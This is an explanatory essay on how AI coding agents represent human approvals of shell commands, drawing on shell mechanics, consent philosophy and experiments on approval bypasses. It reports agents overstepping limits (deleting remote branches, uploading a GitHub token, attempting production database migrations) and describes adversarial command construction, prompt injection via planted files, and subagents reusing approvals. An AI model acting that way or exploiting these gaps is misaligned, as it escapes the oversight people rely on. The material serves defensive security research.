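# How AI coding agents should represent what a human has approved

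## How a proposed command becomes an action on the machine

A coding agent is software that uses a language model to do programming work, such as reading and editing a project's files, running tests and checking the results. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. These agents do much of their work through the shell, the program on Unix-like systems that takes a line of text such as `npm test` and starts other programs from it. A shell command can do almost anything the user could do at the keyboard, including deleting or publishing the project. Most agents therefore ask a person to approve at least some commands before running them.

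An *approval* is that person's decision that the agent may do something. It can apply to a single command, or the software can keep it as a *saved rule* and apply it to later commands without asking again. A saved rule needs a *representation*, a stored form that the software can compare with later commands, such as a command's exact characters, the name of a program, or a list of files that may change. Choosing a representation is hard because the text of a shell command does not fully determine what will happen. The result also depends on how the shell rewrites the text, how the program interprets it, and what the files on the disk contain.

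### The agent's loop

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and describes an agent as a model plus a harness, meaning everything except the model. The split matters for approvals because the model only writes text. With Anthropic's bash tool for developers, Claude replies with a block that names a command, and the developer's application runs the command in its own shell session and returns the output.

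Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest system in the comparison, does little more than run a loop. It sends the conversation so far to the model, extracts the proposed commands from the reply, runs each one, adds the output to the conversation and repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a limit on steps, cost or time. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and running the tests is a typical way to verify.

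Larger agents check each command the model proposes before the shell runs it. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks every command it matches, an ask rule prompts the person for approval, and an allow rule lets the command run without a prompt. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule, as Anthropic explains in its documentation. Commands on a built-in read-only list, such as `ls` and `cat`, normally run without a prompt, and in manual mode most remaining commands need the person's approval. The harness makes all these checks, so an instruction in the user's prompt may change what the model proposes but not what the software allows.

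Because the agent works in a loop, it can continue after a refusal. A person who answers No in Claude Code can attach a reason, which the software passes to the model, and the model may then propose something else. A No without a reason stops the turn in the main conversation. A checker therefore faces a series of commands, and the model writes each one after seeing what happened to the earlier ones.

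### The approval prompt

The documentation for Claude Code shows what the person sees when the agent wants to run `npm test`. The command belongs to npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, and it runs a project's tests. Under the title "Bash command" the prompt displays a short description, "Run the test suite", then the command itself, then the question whether to proceed. There are four answers:

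- Yes
- Yes, and don't ask again for: `npm test *`
- Yes, and switch to auto mode
- No

"Yes" approves only this run. "Don't ask again" saves a prefix rule, which matches every command that begins with given words. Here it matches `npm test` alone or with anything after it. Anthropic's agent stores the rule in a settings file at the root of the project's repository, and the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository, but an approval to modify files lasts only until the session ends. Auto mode hands later decisions to a model approver, a language model that decides in the person's place whether an action may run. Gemini CLI has a similar dialog, in which Barbaste and colleagues found the choices to approve once, approve always or reject.

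In this example, a person who chooses "don't ask again" has seen one two-word command but approves a whole family of them. Anthropic tries to make the scope of this lasting approval clear by offering it only where the prompt can show everything it would allow. The prompt does show what text the approval covers, because the asterisk is on the screen, but most of what the matching commands will do doesn't appear in their text.

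### From text to effect

If the person answers Yes, the harness passes the command's eight characters to the shell. GNU's *3.1.1 Shell Operation*, from the manual for the widely used shell Bash, describes what happens next. The shell reads the text and breaks it into words and operators, following the rules for quotation marks and replacing any aliases (abbreviations that the user has defined). It then parses the pieces into commands. Here the result is one simple command of two words. An operator such as `&&` or `|` would have joined several commands in one line, and a checker that treats them separately has to split the line where the shell does.

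The shell then performs expansion, replacing parts of the text with other text. Many ordinary commands need this, though `npm test` does not. In `wc -l src/*.py`, which counts lines, the shell replaces the wildcard pattern with the names of matching files, so the same command can pass different words to `wc` when the files change. GNU's *3.5 Shell Expansions* gives a fixed order in which the shell expands variables and command substitutions before it splits the results into words, and expands filename wildcards after that. Word splitting and wildcards can both add words that were not in the original text.

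Expansion can also have effects of its own. Command substitution runs one command to insert its output into another. In `echo "$(git clean -f)"`, an example from the Claude Code documentation, git deletes untracked files before `echo` runs. Wildcards can also be risky, because a program may treat an expanded filename as an option. In manual mode, Claude Code therefore prompts the user when an unquoted wildcard appears in commands such as `find` or `sed`, where an expanded name could act as a flag like `-delete`.

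The shell then carries out redirections, which send output to a file or take input from one, and removes them from the list of words. If the agent had proposed `npm test > results.txt`, the shell itself would open the file for writing, and npm would receive the same two words as before.

The shell works out what `npm` refers to only at this point. According to GNU's *3.7.2 Command Search and Execution*, it looks first for a shell function of that name, then for a built-in command, and then for an executable file in the directories listed in the PATH variable. The word in the approval is therefore a name, and the machine's current settings determine which file it refers to.

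Linux starts the program with a system call named execve. CS50's *execve*, a copy of the Linux manual page, explains that the call takes the path of a file, an *argument list* and an *environment*. The argument list holds the separate words that the program receives, here `npm` and `test`, after the shell has processed every quotation mark, variable and wildcard. The environment is a set of strings of the form `name=value`, including one for PATH. A process that another process starts is called a *child process*, and it inherits a copy of its parent's environment.

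Two identical argument lists can produce different behaviour because programs also read environment variables. One variable sets which C compiler `make` uses, and others change which libraries the system loads into a program. The Linux manual page *environ(7)* warns that many a system command "has been tricked into mischief" by a user who set unusual values. For an agent, it also matters how long these settings last. The bash tool for developers keeps one shell process alive between commands, so a variable set by one command is still there for the next. Anthropic's Claude Code runs each command in a separate process, where a change of directory carries over in some cases but environment variables do not.

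Then npm interprets the two words by its own rules. For `test`, it looks up the entry in the `package.json` file where the project defines its test command. In npm's example, the entry is `node test.js`. If the file also has entries named `pretest` and `posttest`, npm runs those before and after the test entry. It treats words beginning with two dashes as its own options unless they follow a bare `--`, which marks where the script's options begin. If the setting `ignore-scripts` is on, npm still runs the test entry but skips `pretest` and `posttest`.

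npm starts another shell for each entry. As npm's *scripts* explains, it passes the line from `package.json` to `/bin/sh` (or `cmd.exe` on Windows) and runs it from the package root, regardless of the agent's working directory. It also adds a directory of programs from the project's dependencies to PATH. The new shell repeats the splitting, expansion and lookup on text that the model did not propose and the prompt did not display. It then starts Node.js, which runs `test.js`, which may start further programs, each with its own argument list.

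The harness checks none of these later commands. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* state that rules at this layer "govern tool calls, not the processes they start". Anthropic likewise warns that its file rules do not apply to a Python or Node script that opens a file itself.

The chain ends with the command's *effects*: the files it reads or changes, the programs it starts, and the network connections it makes. A normal test suite reads the source code and perhaps writes a report, but the text `npm test` doesn't limit it to those effects. `package.json` and `test.js` are also in the *workspace*, the project directory that the agent is there to edit, so the same approved text can lead to different effects an hour later.

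### Where an approval can attach

Each stage offers something that software can store and compare.

| Stage | In the case of `npm test` | Form of approval that attaches there |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | "Fix the login bug and make sure the tests pass" | The task in ordinary words |
| Command text | Eight characters | Exact text, or a prefix or wildcard |
| Words and operators | One simple command, two words | Parsed structure |
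| Lookup and start | The file that `npm` leads to, with its argument list | Program |
| The program's own reading | "Run this project's tests" | Named operation with typed arguments |
| Child processes and effects | A second shell, Node.js, files, connections | Limits on effects, or effects observed in a trial run |

If a human approves a task before any command exists, someone or something must still judge whether `npm test` serves that task. Approval can instead refer to a named operation, such as a "run tests" tool that the harness offers the model, with a field for which tests to run. This can avoid having the shell interpret text the model wrote. A human can also approve limits on effects. A sandbox, in which the operating system restricts what a process and its children can touch, applies however the command is worded.

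A person can read the text of a command, and software can check it, before anything runs. But each step from the text to its effect depends on facts the text doesn't contain, such as the contents of a directory, the value of a variable or a line in `package.json`. Approving the text doesn't keep those facts from changing, so a separate mechanism has to. Many different texts can also start the same program, so Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a shell command covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

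### Why a proposal may be dangerous

How much this looseness matters depends on why the agent proposed the command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from early 2026, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

An overeager agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it came across. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted migrations against a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness.

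An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy or someone else's branch for its own. This seems to be at least part of what happened in another incident, where a user asked the agent to cancel "my job". The agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, though that job might have belonged to somebody else.

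In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output, and when the agent reads them, they redirect it from the user's task to the attacker's. The remaining possibility is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. When the article appeared, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluated every model it released for misalignment.

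Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action, but the differences between the cases matter for a saved rule. An overeager or mistaken agent usually writes commands in the ordinary way, without tailoring them to the checker, so a rule that recognises the ordinary form of a dangerous command will probably catch many of them. The UT Austin slides call such deny patterns guardrails against accidents, which seems about right. An attacker has a reason to choose wording that a saved rule allows for an effect the person never had in mind, and a misaligned model would too.

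*Adversarial command construction* is a name for that situation. The term has to cover any text that someone other than the user has shaped for that purpose, not just whole commands, because the stages above show that a fragment is enough. A filename that a stranger chose can become one of the program's arguments when the shell expands a wildcard. A line that a stranger wrote in `package.json` becomes a command when npm starts its second shell. Neither case requires an error by the model. In a freshly downloaded repository, the model may propose `npm test` in good faith and the person may approve it carefully, but npm will still run the stranger's line.

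## What it means for an approval to cover a command

An approval *covers* a command when the command falls within what the person approved, and anyone who designs a checker has to decide what that requires. For example, when a person approves `npm test` in a downloaded repository and npm runs a line that a stranger wrote, it is unclear whether the person approved that line. One could say they did, because the line is part of what `npm test` does there, or that they approved only running the project's tests, which doesn't include the stranger's line.

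### One command in two workspaces

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difficulty in *Shall We Approve?* with a user who asks an agent to remove a project's build products and recompile. The agent proposes running `make clean` and then `make`, on one line. The program `make` reads a Makefile, which lists named targets and the shell commands for each. `make clean` runs the commands under the target `clean`, which by convention deletes the files a build generates, and `make` alone then rebuilds the project.

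In workspace B, the `clean` target deletes only `build/`. In workspace A, it deletes `src/`, which holds the source code, and `.git/`, which holds the local history that might have restored it. The request and the command are the same in both, so an approver who sees only those can't tell the workspaces apart.

A command's effects alone don't show whether an approval covers it, either. As Wu and colleagues point out, deleting the same files can be the purpose of one task and a disaster in another. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox and has a model compare the observed effects with the task.

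### Two ways to fall outside an approval

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) gives the most exact definition so far. An approval specifies who gave it, which agent and session were present, which tool it concerns, and a scope such as an exact text or a prefix. A later command can fall outside the approval because it doesn't match one of these, for example if its text is different or another agent issues it. A command can also match all of them and still do something the approval did not permit. In workspace A, `make clean` matches the approved text exactly but deletes the source code.

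Wang began by comparing the approved action directly with the executed one, but gave that up because a rule like `npm run test *` exists before any particular command does. The definition therefore separates the grant $G$ from a later call $c$:

$$G = (\text{principal},\ \text{agent},\ \text{session},\ \text{tool},\ \text{scope})$$

$$c = (\text{agent},\ \text{session},\ \text{tool},\ \text{arguments})$$

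The principal is the person who approves. The state of the machine when $c$ starts is $\sigma$. It includes the PATH variable, the repository's configuration and any installed hooks, which are scripts that a program such as git runs automatically at certain moments. $E(c,\sigma)$ is the set of effects that follow, including those of child processes. $D_G(c)$ is true if $c$ is admissible under $G$, and $\mathrm{Perm}_G(c)$ is the set of effects that $G$ permits for $c$. The approval covers the command when both of these hold:

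$$D_G(c) \quad\text{and}\quad E(c,\sigma) \subseteq \mathrm{Perm}_G(c)$$

Wang states the condition as a failure, in which the harness runs $c$ without asking again even though one of the two is false. Wang observed both kinds of failure in an experiment with Claude Code.

The first condition is much easier to check, because software can evaluate $D_G(c)$ by comparing recorded fields before anything runs. The second depends on $\sigma$, which contains the Makefile and everything it leads to. Stricter text matching would not help in workspace A, because the text already matches.

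The formula does not define what belongs in $\mathrm{Perm}_G(c)$. For `make clean`, it presumably includes deleting `build/` but not deleting `src/`, though neither directory appears in the command.

### What fixes the scope

Philosophers face the same problem with consent between people. *The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty 2021) defines the scope of someone's consent as the range of actions they permit by giving it. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, uses the example of lending a friend a summer home. The friend may stay there, but that doesn't settle whether they may bring a partner or a dog. A harness has no duties, so the duties in this literature would fall on the people who build and configure it. The competing answers about what consent covers still apply fairly well to approvals given to an agent.

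One answer is that an approval covers what the person intended it to cover. On this view, the friend may bring the dog if and only if the owner means to allow it. The argument from autonomy is that consent matters because it lets people control their own boundaries, and controlling whether they consent is worth little without controlling what they consent to. Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is an attitude and can change what is permissible without anyone communicating it. Intention also gives the natural verdict on `make clean`, since the user meant to allow deleting the build products.

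Dougherty's main objection concerns mistakes. Suppose the owner tells a friend, "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, but the friend's dog is a Labrador. The owner never intended to admit a Labrador, yet the friend seems to have permission to bring it. Woodard notes that a defender of the intention view could reply that the owner didn't consent, and that the friend is merely blameless for acting as if the owner had.

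A more general problem is that people never know everything about what they consent to. Manson (2018), in an essay also titled *The Scope of Consent*, imagines a patient who agrees to a blood test without knowing that the syringe comes from Scotland, and so can't have intended to permit a test with a Scottish syringe. If intention alone fixed the scope of consent, no action would ever be permissible, since every action has features that nobody thought about. Manson therefore interprets intentions in light of background norms. Puncturing someone's skin requires consent but using Scottish goods doesn't, so the patient has to know about the needle but not where it comes from.

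A user who approves `make clean` can permit the removal of build products they don't know about, but destroying the source code would need separate permission. Manson distinguishes agreeing to something, which requires knowing about it, from permitting it, which doesn't. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, observes that people consent to particular propositions, and that their consent does not transfer even to closely related ones. By that reasoning, approving "run `make clean`" is different from approving "delete `src/`", even where they are the same event. But the same reasoning would also exclude deleting a file in `build/` that the user had never heard of.

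A second answer is that the scope is whatever the person successfully communicates. On this view, the friend may bring the dog if the owner intends to allow it and the friend correctly understands this. Supporters argue that consent gives people control over others only when those others act because of it. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* similarly requires both sides to share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change. This second answer still requires the intention, so the Labrador case counts against it too. It also fits saved rules badly. A person who chooses "don't ask again" may be thinking of "my tests" while the software stores the pattern `npm test *`. Taken strictly, the account would seem to leave many saved rules covering very little, because the two sides never shared an understanding.

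On Dougherty's own account, the scope of consent depends on evidence. Consent covers an action if the person has given it and not withdrawn it, and if the evidence sufficiently supports reading it as meant for that action. The relevant evidence is what is already available to the receiver and what the receiver would have after making the checks they owe. Conventions, context and past dealings all count, and the evidence has to be stronger when a misunderstanding would do more harm. The rationale is that a person who acts on consent should be able to justify the act to whoever gave it. For `make clean`, this sensibly implies that whoever acts on the approval should read the Makefile first, because reading it takes a moment and a mistake could do serious damage.

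Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, objects that evidence doesn't determine what consent covers. A patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, and the doctor can't tell whether the patient means to include a biopsy. Under Dougherty's principle, the consent does not yet include one. If the doctor then learns enough about how the patient speaks for the evidence to be sufficient, the consent expands to include the biopsy, even though the patient has done nothing more. Ichikawa thinks the patient either consented to the biopsy from the start or didn't, and that weak evidence creates a separate duty to check. Woodard adds that Dougherty's principle is demanding and hard to apply, since the parties to a dispute will often disagree about which evidence matters.

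Under all three accounts, the approval does not cover the deletion in workspace A. The results differ when the user is the one who is mistaken. Suppose the user has forgotten that `build/` in workspace B also holds the only copy of a report. Under the intention account, the approval arguably does not cover deleting the report, but under the evidence account it does, unless the agent had some reason to look for a report there.

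Software can't do better than the evidence it has here, so it seems fairer to judge a checker by that evidence. It is still worth keeping Ichikawa's distinction between whether the person approved an action and whether the software had good enough grounds to proceed without asking. Prompting the person improves those grounds but shouldn't change what the earlier approval meant.

### Why Wang uses a stated policy

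Wang writes down how to read each approval before giving results, rather than guessing what any user had in mind. Claude Code's settings don't fully specify which commands and effects an approval includes, and nobody has validated a model of what users believe they are approving. With an explicit policy, readers can test the results against it and dispute the policy separately. However, a violation shows only a departure from Wang's reading, and some users might not have minded the result.

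Under this policy, a command must match the approved text byte for byte or, for a prefix approval, begin with the approved prefix. The agent and session must be the ones present when the person approved, unless the configuration explicitly allows others. The command may have only the effects that are named in the approved text or that result directly from running it. For example, an ordinary test runner may read its usual test files. However, for each scenario Wang lists one effect that the approved text does not permit, such as a child process reading a file that is not mentioned in the rule.

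The text `make clean` names no directory, so the approval covers `build/` and not `src/` because of the usual meaning of `clean`. Wang's policy depends on the same kind of background knowledge that Manson and Dougherty describe, although the policy fixes the command's interpretation in advance.

The rule about sessions is more debatable. Wang calls it a stipulation and accepts that a person could authorise future sessions in advance. A user who chooses Claude Code's "don't ask again", knowing that it carries over to later sessions, has arguably done so. The approval less obviously covers a subagent, another agent that the first starts to do part of the work, because the prompt doesn't mention subagents.

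### Four tests

Wang sorts failures by the field that should have stopped them. To compare representations, it is more useful to fix a few situations and see what each representation does in them. The `make` example supplies all four:

1. **The same words in a different workspace.** A person approves `make clean` in workspace B, and the agent later proposes it in workspace A. A good representation covers the command in B only.
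2. **Different words with the same effect.** In workspace B, `rm -r build` deletes the same directory as `make clean`. A good representation treats them alike.
3. **A permitted program that starts another.** `make` starts a shell, which starts `rm` or a compiler. The limits of the approval should still apply to those programs.
4. **An approval used later or by another agent.** Someone edits the Makefile after lunch, or the main agent passes the job to a subagent. The approval should last only as long, and extend only as far, as the person had reason to expect.

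When an allow rule fails the second test, the person gets a needless prompt. Failure is worse for a deny rule, because the refused effect can still happen when the command is worded differently.

The fourth test has no general right answer, because people rarely say how long a permission lasts. In one of Manson's cases, a man asks for a kiss, hears yes, leaves the room and comes back to claim it twenty years later. The permission has lapsed by then, even though nobody set a time limit. Software can't apply an unstated limit like this unless a designer builds it in. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) lists changes that can make an old authorisation doubtful even if the policy stays the same: a new model or harness, different memory, a different arrangement of subagents, or a new phase of the task.

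The first and fourth tests also take in the stranger's line in `package.json`, since a Makefile can carry one just as easily.

### Four standards, and why they conflict

The tests show where a representation fails. How much a failure matters depends on what people want from an approval, and there are four standards to weigh:

- It admits nothing that the person did not approve.
- It asks little needlessly.
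- The approver can understand it.
- It stays true over time, as files, agents and tasks change.

Understanding has to be listed separately because the other three don't guarantee it. Wang treats the wording of the prompt as separate from coverage, so a command can satisfy both halves of the formula even if the person never understood what they approved.

No simple way of storing an approval for `make clean` does well on every standard. A rule that stores only the command's text is easy to read and never prompts the user again, but it also allows the Makefile from workspace A. If the software also stores a digest of the Makefile (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does), it will detect that substitution. But it will also prompt the user again after someone corrects a typo in a comment, and it will miss changes to any script the Makefile calls.

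In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) measured this trade-off in the histories of 20 public repositories. Each has a file that someone might approve, usually an automated workflow, that causes other files to be read when it runs. Hossen calls a stored approval *sound* if it records every repository file that the run would read according to its configuration, and *exact* if it records no others. Of 5,251 commits (saved versions of a project), 542 changed at least one file that the run reads. In 296 of those, the approved file itself did not change.

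| What the approval records | Commits after which the software asks again | Relevant commits it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The command's text | None | 542 |
| The approved file | 246 | 296 |
| Every file the run reads | 542 | None |
| The whole commit | All 5,251 | None |

These figures count changes that a check can't detect, whether or not they cause harm. All the commits were ordinary development, so an approver would probably have accepted most of the 296. Three repositories account for 203 of them, and Hossen chose the repositories because their workflows lead to other files, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Whatever the exact numbers, kinds of approval that miss fewer changes require asking the human more often.

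Recording every file the run reads looks like the best compromise, at about one new approval request for every ten commits. But such an approval is harder to understand, because the sets in Hossen's sample contain between 2 and 44 files, and few people will read 44 files at a prompt. Listing the files is also difficult. When Hossen asked Codex CLI and Claude Code to identify the files behind one cloud deployment, 16 runs produced five different sets, and two runs left out every file that described the infrastructure.

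A coding agent would also trigger approval requests much more often than one commit in ten, because it edits files between commands. `make` reads the source code to compile it, so an approval tied to everything `make` reads would lapse after almost every edit. Leaving the source files out of the record would stop those requests, but `npm test` runs code from the edited source files.

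## Approving the exact text of one command

The narrowest approval that software can store is the exact text of a command, which it compares with later commands character for character. The software can apply the approval to a single run or save it as a rule. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, a rule with no asterisk matches one exact command. *Explore Agentic Development*, a guide to agents in Microsoft's VS Code editor, describes a menu where the user separately chooses what to approve (the exact command, a prefix or every command) and how long the approval lasts (this session, this workspace or always).

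Salesforce tells users of its coding assistant, Agentforce Vibes, that exact matching is always safer. An exact rule is surely safer than a broader one, but whether it is safe in itself depends on how much of the action the command's text determines.

### Why exact text seems safest

An exact rule covers only the command the person read, while a broader rule also covers commands that nobody has seen yet. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent systems, found that the most common approval prompt in products lets the user make a yes or no permanent, and that each such click enlarges what the agent may do. An exact rule limits that growth to one command per click.

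Exact matching also resists adversarial wording well. The checker compares characters without parsing them, so there is no parser mismatch to exploit. An attacker who has redirected the model can't invent a new phrasing that matches the rule. The attacker can still choose when the model issues the approved text and change anything the text doesn't specify.

Approving only the exact text of a command means the agent has to interrupt the human more often. `rm -r build` and `rm -r build/` differ by one character and normally delete the same directory, but an exact rule for one doesn't cover the other. An exact deny rule is close to useless for the same reason.

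Products loosen the comparison slightly to avoid some of these prompts. Claude Code removes certain wrappers before comparing, such as `timeout 30`, which only limits how long the command after it can run. Exact rules are also a problem for commands that contain an asterisk, because Claude Code reads an asterisk in a rule as a wildcard. For a `find` command that deletes files matching `*.tmp`, Anthropic recommends approving it each time or writing a custom check.

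### What the text leaves open

GitLab's *Duo should remember command/tool approvals*, a proposal for the company's coding assistant, would store only the exact command a user approved. Its example is `npm install`, which installs whatever packages the project's `package.json` lists when it runs, so the same command can install different software next week. Similarly, a person may approve `git push` after reading the commits it will publish, but a saved rule for the same text would also let the agent publish commits written later.

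The working directory matters too, since `make clean` uses the Makefile it finds there. The approval request in Codex CLI includes the directory alongside the command, according to Docs.rs' *codex-protocol 0.63.0*, a reference for the program's message format. According to an August 2026 bug report described in Mercer's *Codex Keeps Asking for Approval?*, Codex also compares the directory when it looks up an approval for the session, so a user who has approved a command is asked again once the agent moves to another folder. The user who reported this considered it a fault, but it satisfies the first of the four tests.

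Anthropic's Claude Code can change directory or run a read-only git command without asking, but it asks when one command line does both, because git may run hooks that belong to the new directory. It also asks when a command sets PATH, even if the rest of the line only reads. These prompts catch changes that are visible in the command, but not a PATH that was already unusual when the session began, or a hook in the directory where the agent is already working.

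### The commit that included too much

Wang uses a git hook to show how an exact approval can fail without an attacker. Git builds a commit from the changes that someone has *staged*, or marked for inclusion. Suppose a person approves `git commit -m "wip"` in a repository with a hook that runs `git add -A`, which stages all changed files, before every commit. Wang describes this as a common project convention. When the agent later runs the exact command the person approved, the hook stages an edit to a file of scratch notes, and the commit includes it.

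Wang ran this case 20 times with Claude Code. The approved commit went through in nine runs, and the hook added the notes in all nine. In ten other runs, the model tried a commit with narrower wording, such as one naming only the source file, and Claude Code refused it because it didn't match the rule. In the remaining run, the model never tried to commit. The notes ended up in the commit in 45% of runs (95% interval 26–66%), but this figure largely reflects how often the model typed the approved text.

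So even though the text comparison worked correctly throughout, the exact rule rejected the commands with the narrower text and allowed the one that did more than the person had approved.

### The rest of the experiment

The commit was one of six kinds of failure that Wang tested. One kind, a change of tool, had two versions, and each test had 19 or 20 valid runs. In every run, Claude Code received saved rules and an ordinary task, with no hostile instructions. Wang planted a marker, such as a line in a file, to show when an action had gone beyond the approval.

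| What differs from the approval | The test | Failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command starts a process that reads a file the rule doesn't name | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| Arguments | An approved commit triggers a hook that adds a file | 9 of 20 | 26–66% |
| Session | A rule set up as if from an earlier session applies without a new prompt | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
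| Tool (a different one) | With web fetching approved for one site, the agent tries to reach another address through the shell | 0 of 19 | 0–17% |
| Tool (same name) | An approved program name leads to a different program | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| Agent | A subagent uses an approval given to the main agent | 18 of 19 | 75–99% |
| Description | The description of a command doesn't name the file it touches | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |

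The same-name test is the clearest evidence that a command's text doesn't determine which program runs. The rule permitted a command that reads files, but a substitute program with the same name wrote to one. In one run, the model explained that it would not use a read permission to write, but the substitute had already written to the file.

These figures don't measure how often approvals fail in ordinary projects. Wang built the environments, planting the hook and the substitute program, and in several tests the approved command was almost certain to have the excluded effect once it ran. The session result only confirms the documented behaviour of saved rules. The description result comes from an automatic search for the file's name, so it doesn't show whether the description would have misled a reader.

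The paper is a single-author working draft from September 2026 and covers one product with one model. All 138 valid runs loaded plugins and a summary of an earlier session, so they weren't fully independent and the intervals are only nominal. Wang tried to repeat the work on Codex CLI but found no decisions about individual commands to observe in its scripted mode.

I still trust the commit result as a demonstration, because one run is enough to show that matching text can have an unapproved effect, and the mechanism is clear. The experiment doesn't show how common such hooks are.

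### Binding an approval to more than its text

Wang's proposed remedy is an *approval token*, which ties the approval to who gave it and the circumstances in which they did. The token is a code computed from seven fields:

$$\text{token} = H_k(\text{principal},\ \text{agent},\ \text{session},\ \text{tool},\ h(\text{arguments}),\ \text{scope},\ \text{expiry})$$

Here $h$ reduces the arguments to a short digest, and $H_k$ combines the fields using a secret key $k$. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute a valid token for different field values. One component creates the token from the approval. Another intercepts each later command, recomputes the code from that command's details, and blocks the command unless it finds a matching, unexpired token. For a pattern such as `npm run test *`, the software puts the pattern itself in the arguments field.

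Wang tested the token mainly by replaying 118 of the recorded runs, leaving out the same-name test. The token stopped all 18 cases in which a subagent had used the main agent's approval, and all 20 in the session test. Six new live runs, three of each kind, gave the same result. However, Claude Code's saved rules don't record a session, so Wang had to invent an identifier for the earlier session. The session test shows that the token detects a mismatch, but Wang never took a real approval from one session and tried it in another.

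All 20 scope failures remained. Failures in the commit test fell from nine to eight, which is not a significant change, and the one failure disappeared only because the model had added `&& git status` to the approved commit, so the text no longer matched exactly. Wang infers that Claude Code's own matcher tolerates such additions. Anthropic's documentation suggests a simpler explanation, that a compound command may run when each part is allowed, and `git status` is read-only. In a live run with the token in place, the model issued the approved text and the hook added the notes as before.

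Better cryptography wouldn't help, because the token depends only on the approval and the command's recorded fields. The approved commit has the same fields whether or not the repository has the hook, so its token can be identical in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the software has to examine something outside the fields, either by reading the hook before it asks for approval or by observing what the command does in a trial run.

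The token also depends on the agent not having the key. Wang's prototype never passes the key to the agent, but it stores the key in a file that the agent's user account can read. Wang says a production system would need a real barrier between the agent and the key.

### Other agents and later sessions

An approval token needs separate fields for the agent and the session. An early version of Wang's token had neither, so a subagent could have reused the main agent's approval and passed the check. A session field alone would not always distinguish the two agents. OpenAI's *Hooks*, the documentation for scripts that Codex runs at set points in its work, states that a subagent's hooks receive the parent's session identifier.

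It is less clear that every such reuse should be stopped. If a person approves one exact command, a subagent that runs it a minute later in the same directory will probably do just what the main agent would have done. The subagent can choose only when to run the command. Timing matters a good deal for `git push`, since it determines what gets published, but a subagent can safely run an approved command that prints a file's length. A strict rule can also keep agents from finishing their work. None of the six live sessions finished its task after the token check refused the command, though the prompts or the model's own choices had ruled out other ways to finish, and Wang didn't test whether the token could allow a legitimate handover.

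The VS Code menu deals with part of this by having the user state how long an approval lasts. That seems better than guessing the duration from a click on "always", though it still doesn't cover subagents.

### When something changes after the approval

Security engineers call the moment when someone examines a thing the *time of check*, and the moment when software acts on it the *time of use*. If the thing can change in between, the check may no longer hold. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies this idea to language-model agents, which often read something in one step and act on it in the next. According to a review of the field, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), *Mind the Gap* combined rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes and merged tool calls, and reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

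With a one-time approval, the gap between the person reading the prompt and the command starting is usually short. Saving the same text as approved stretches that gap to days or months, and every later run relies on the person's original check.

Wang's commit is a different problem, because the hook was there before the approval and hadn't changed. Comparing the repository at the two moments would have found no difference. Rechecking protects a person who understood the situation when they approved, but not someone who didn't know about the hook.

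An expiry time limits how long an approval lasts, but it is a crude substitute for detecting changes. If an approval of `make clean` lasts an hour and someone edits the Makefile after a minute, the approval still covers the command. It also expires after an hour even if nothing has changed. Expiry is most useful as a backstop for changes the software can't detect.

The alternative is to ask again when the approved thing has changed. Claude Code does this on a small scale for its file tools. When a tool opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location the permission check approved. Codex records a hash of each hook definition that the user trusts, and skips new or changed definitions until the user has reviewed them. However, like a digest of a Makefile, the hash does not change when someone edits a script that the definition only names.

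*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) goes further and makes each approval valid for one execution in one state. The software ties the approval to the current task, the plan revision, the policy and an expiry time. Changing the target, value or execution context cancels it. Just before the first action with an effect, the software marks the approval as used, in one indivisible step, so a retry or a parallel process cannot use it again.

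Remote payments under European rules already work in much this way. The code that authorises a payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026, *Approve What, Exactly?*). Agent software is less consistent. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes and could assess this kind of link in eight. In four of those eight, what would run could still change after approval.

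The payment rule is practical because two facts, the amount and the payee, cover most of what the payer cares about. Shell commands have no standard set of facts like this. The set would need to include the staged files and the hook for `git commit -m "wip"`, and the list of packages for `npm install`. Someone has to work out the set for each command before the software can detect a change in it.

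## Allowing and refusing commands by prefix or wildcard

An exact rule matches only one wording of a command, so most agents also offer prefix rules, or wildcard rules that let any part of the command vary. System administrators have long written both kinds of rule in the sudoers file, and its manual describes several ways they go wrong.

### How a sudoers rule matches

On Unix-like systems, `sudo` runs a command with another user's authority, usually root's. Root is the administrator account that can change anything on the machine. The sudoers file lists who may run which commands, on which machines and as which user. It lets an administrator delegate one duty, such as reading logs or resetting passwords, without granting the rest of root's power.

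According to Arch Linux's copy of the sudoers manual, a rule normally names a program by its full path. If the rule lists no arguments, the user may run the program with any arguments. If it lists some, the user's arguments must match them, and an asterisk in the rule matches any run of characters.

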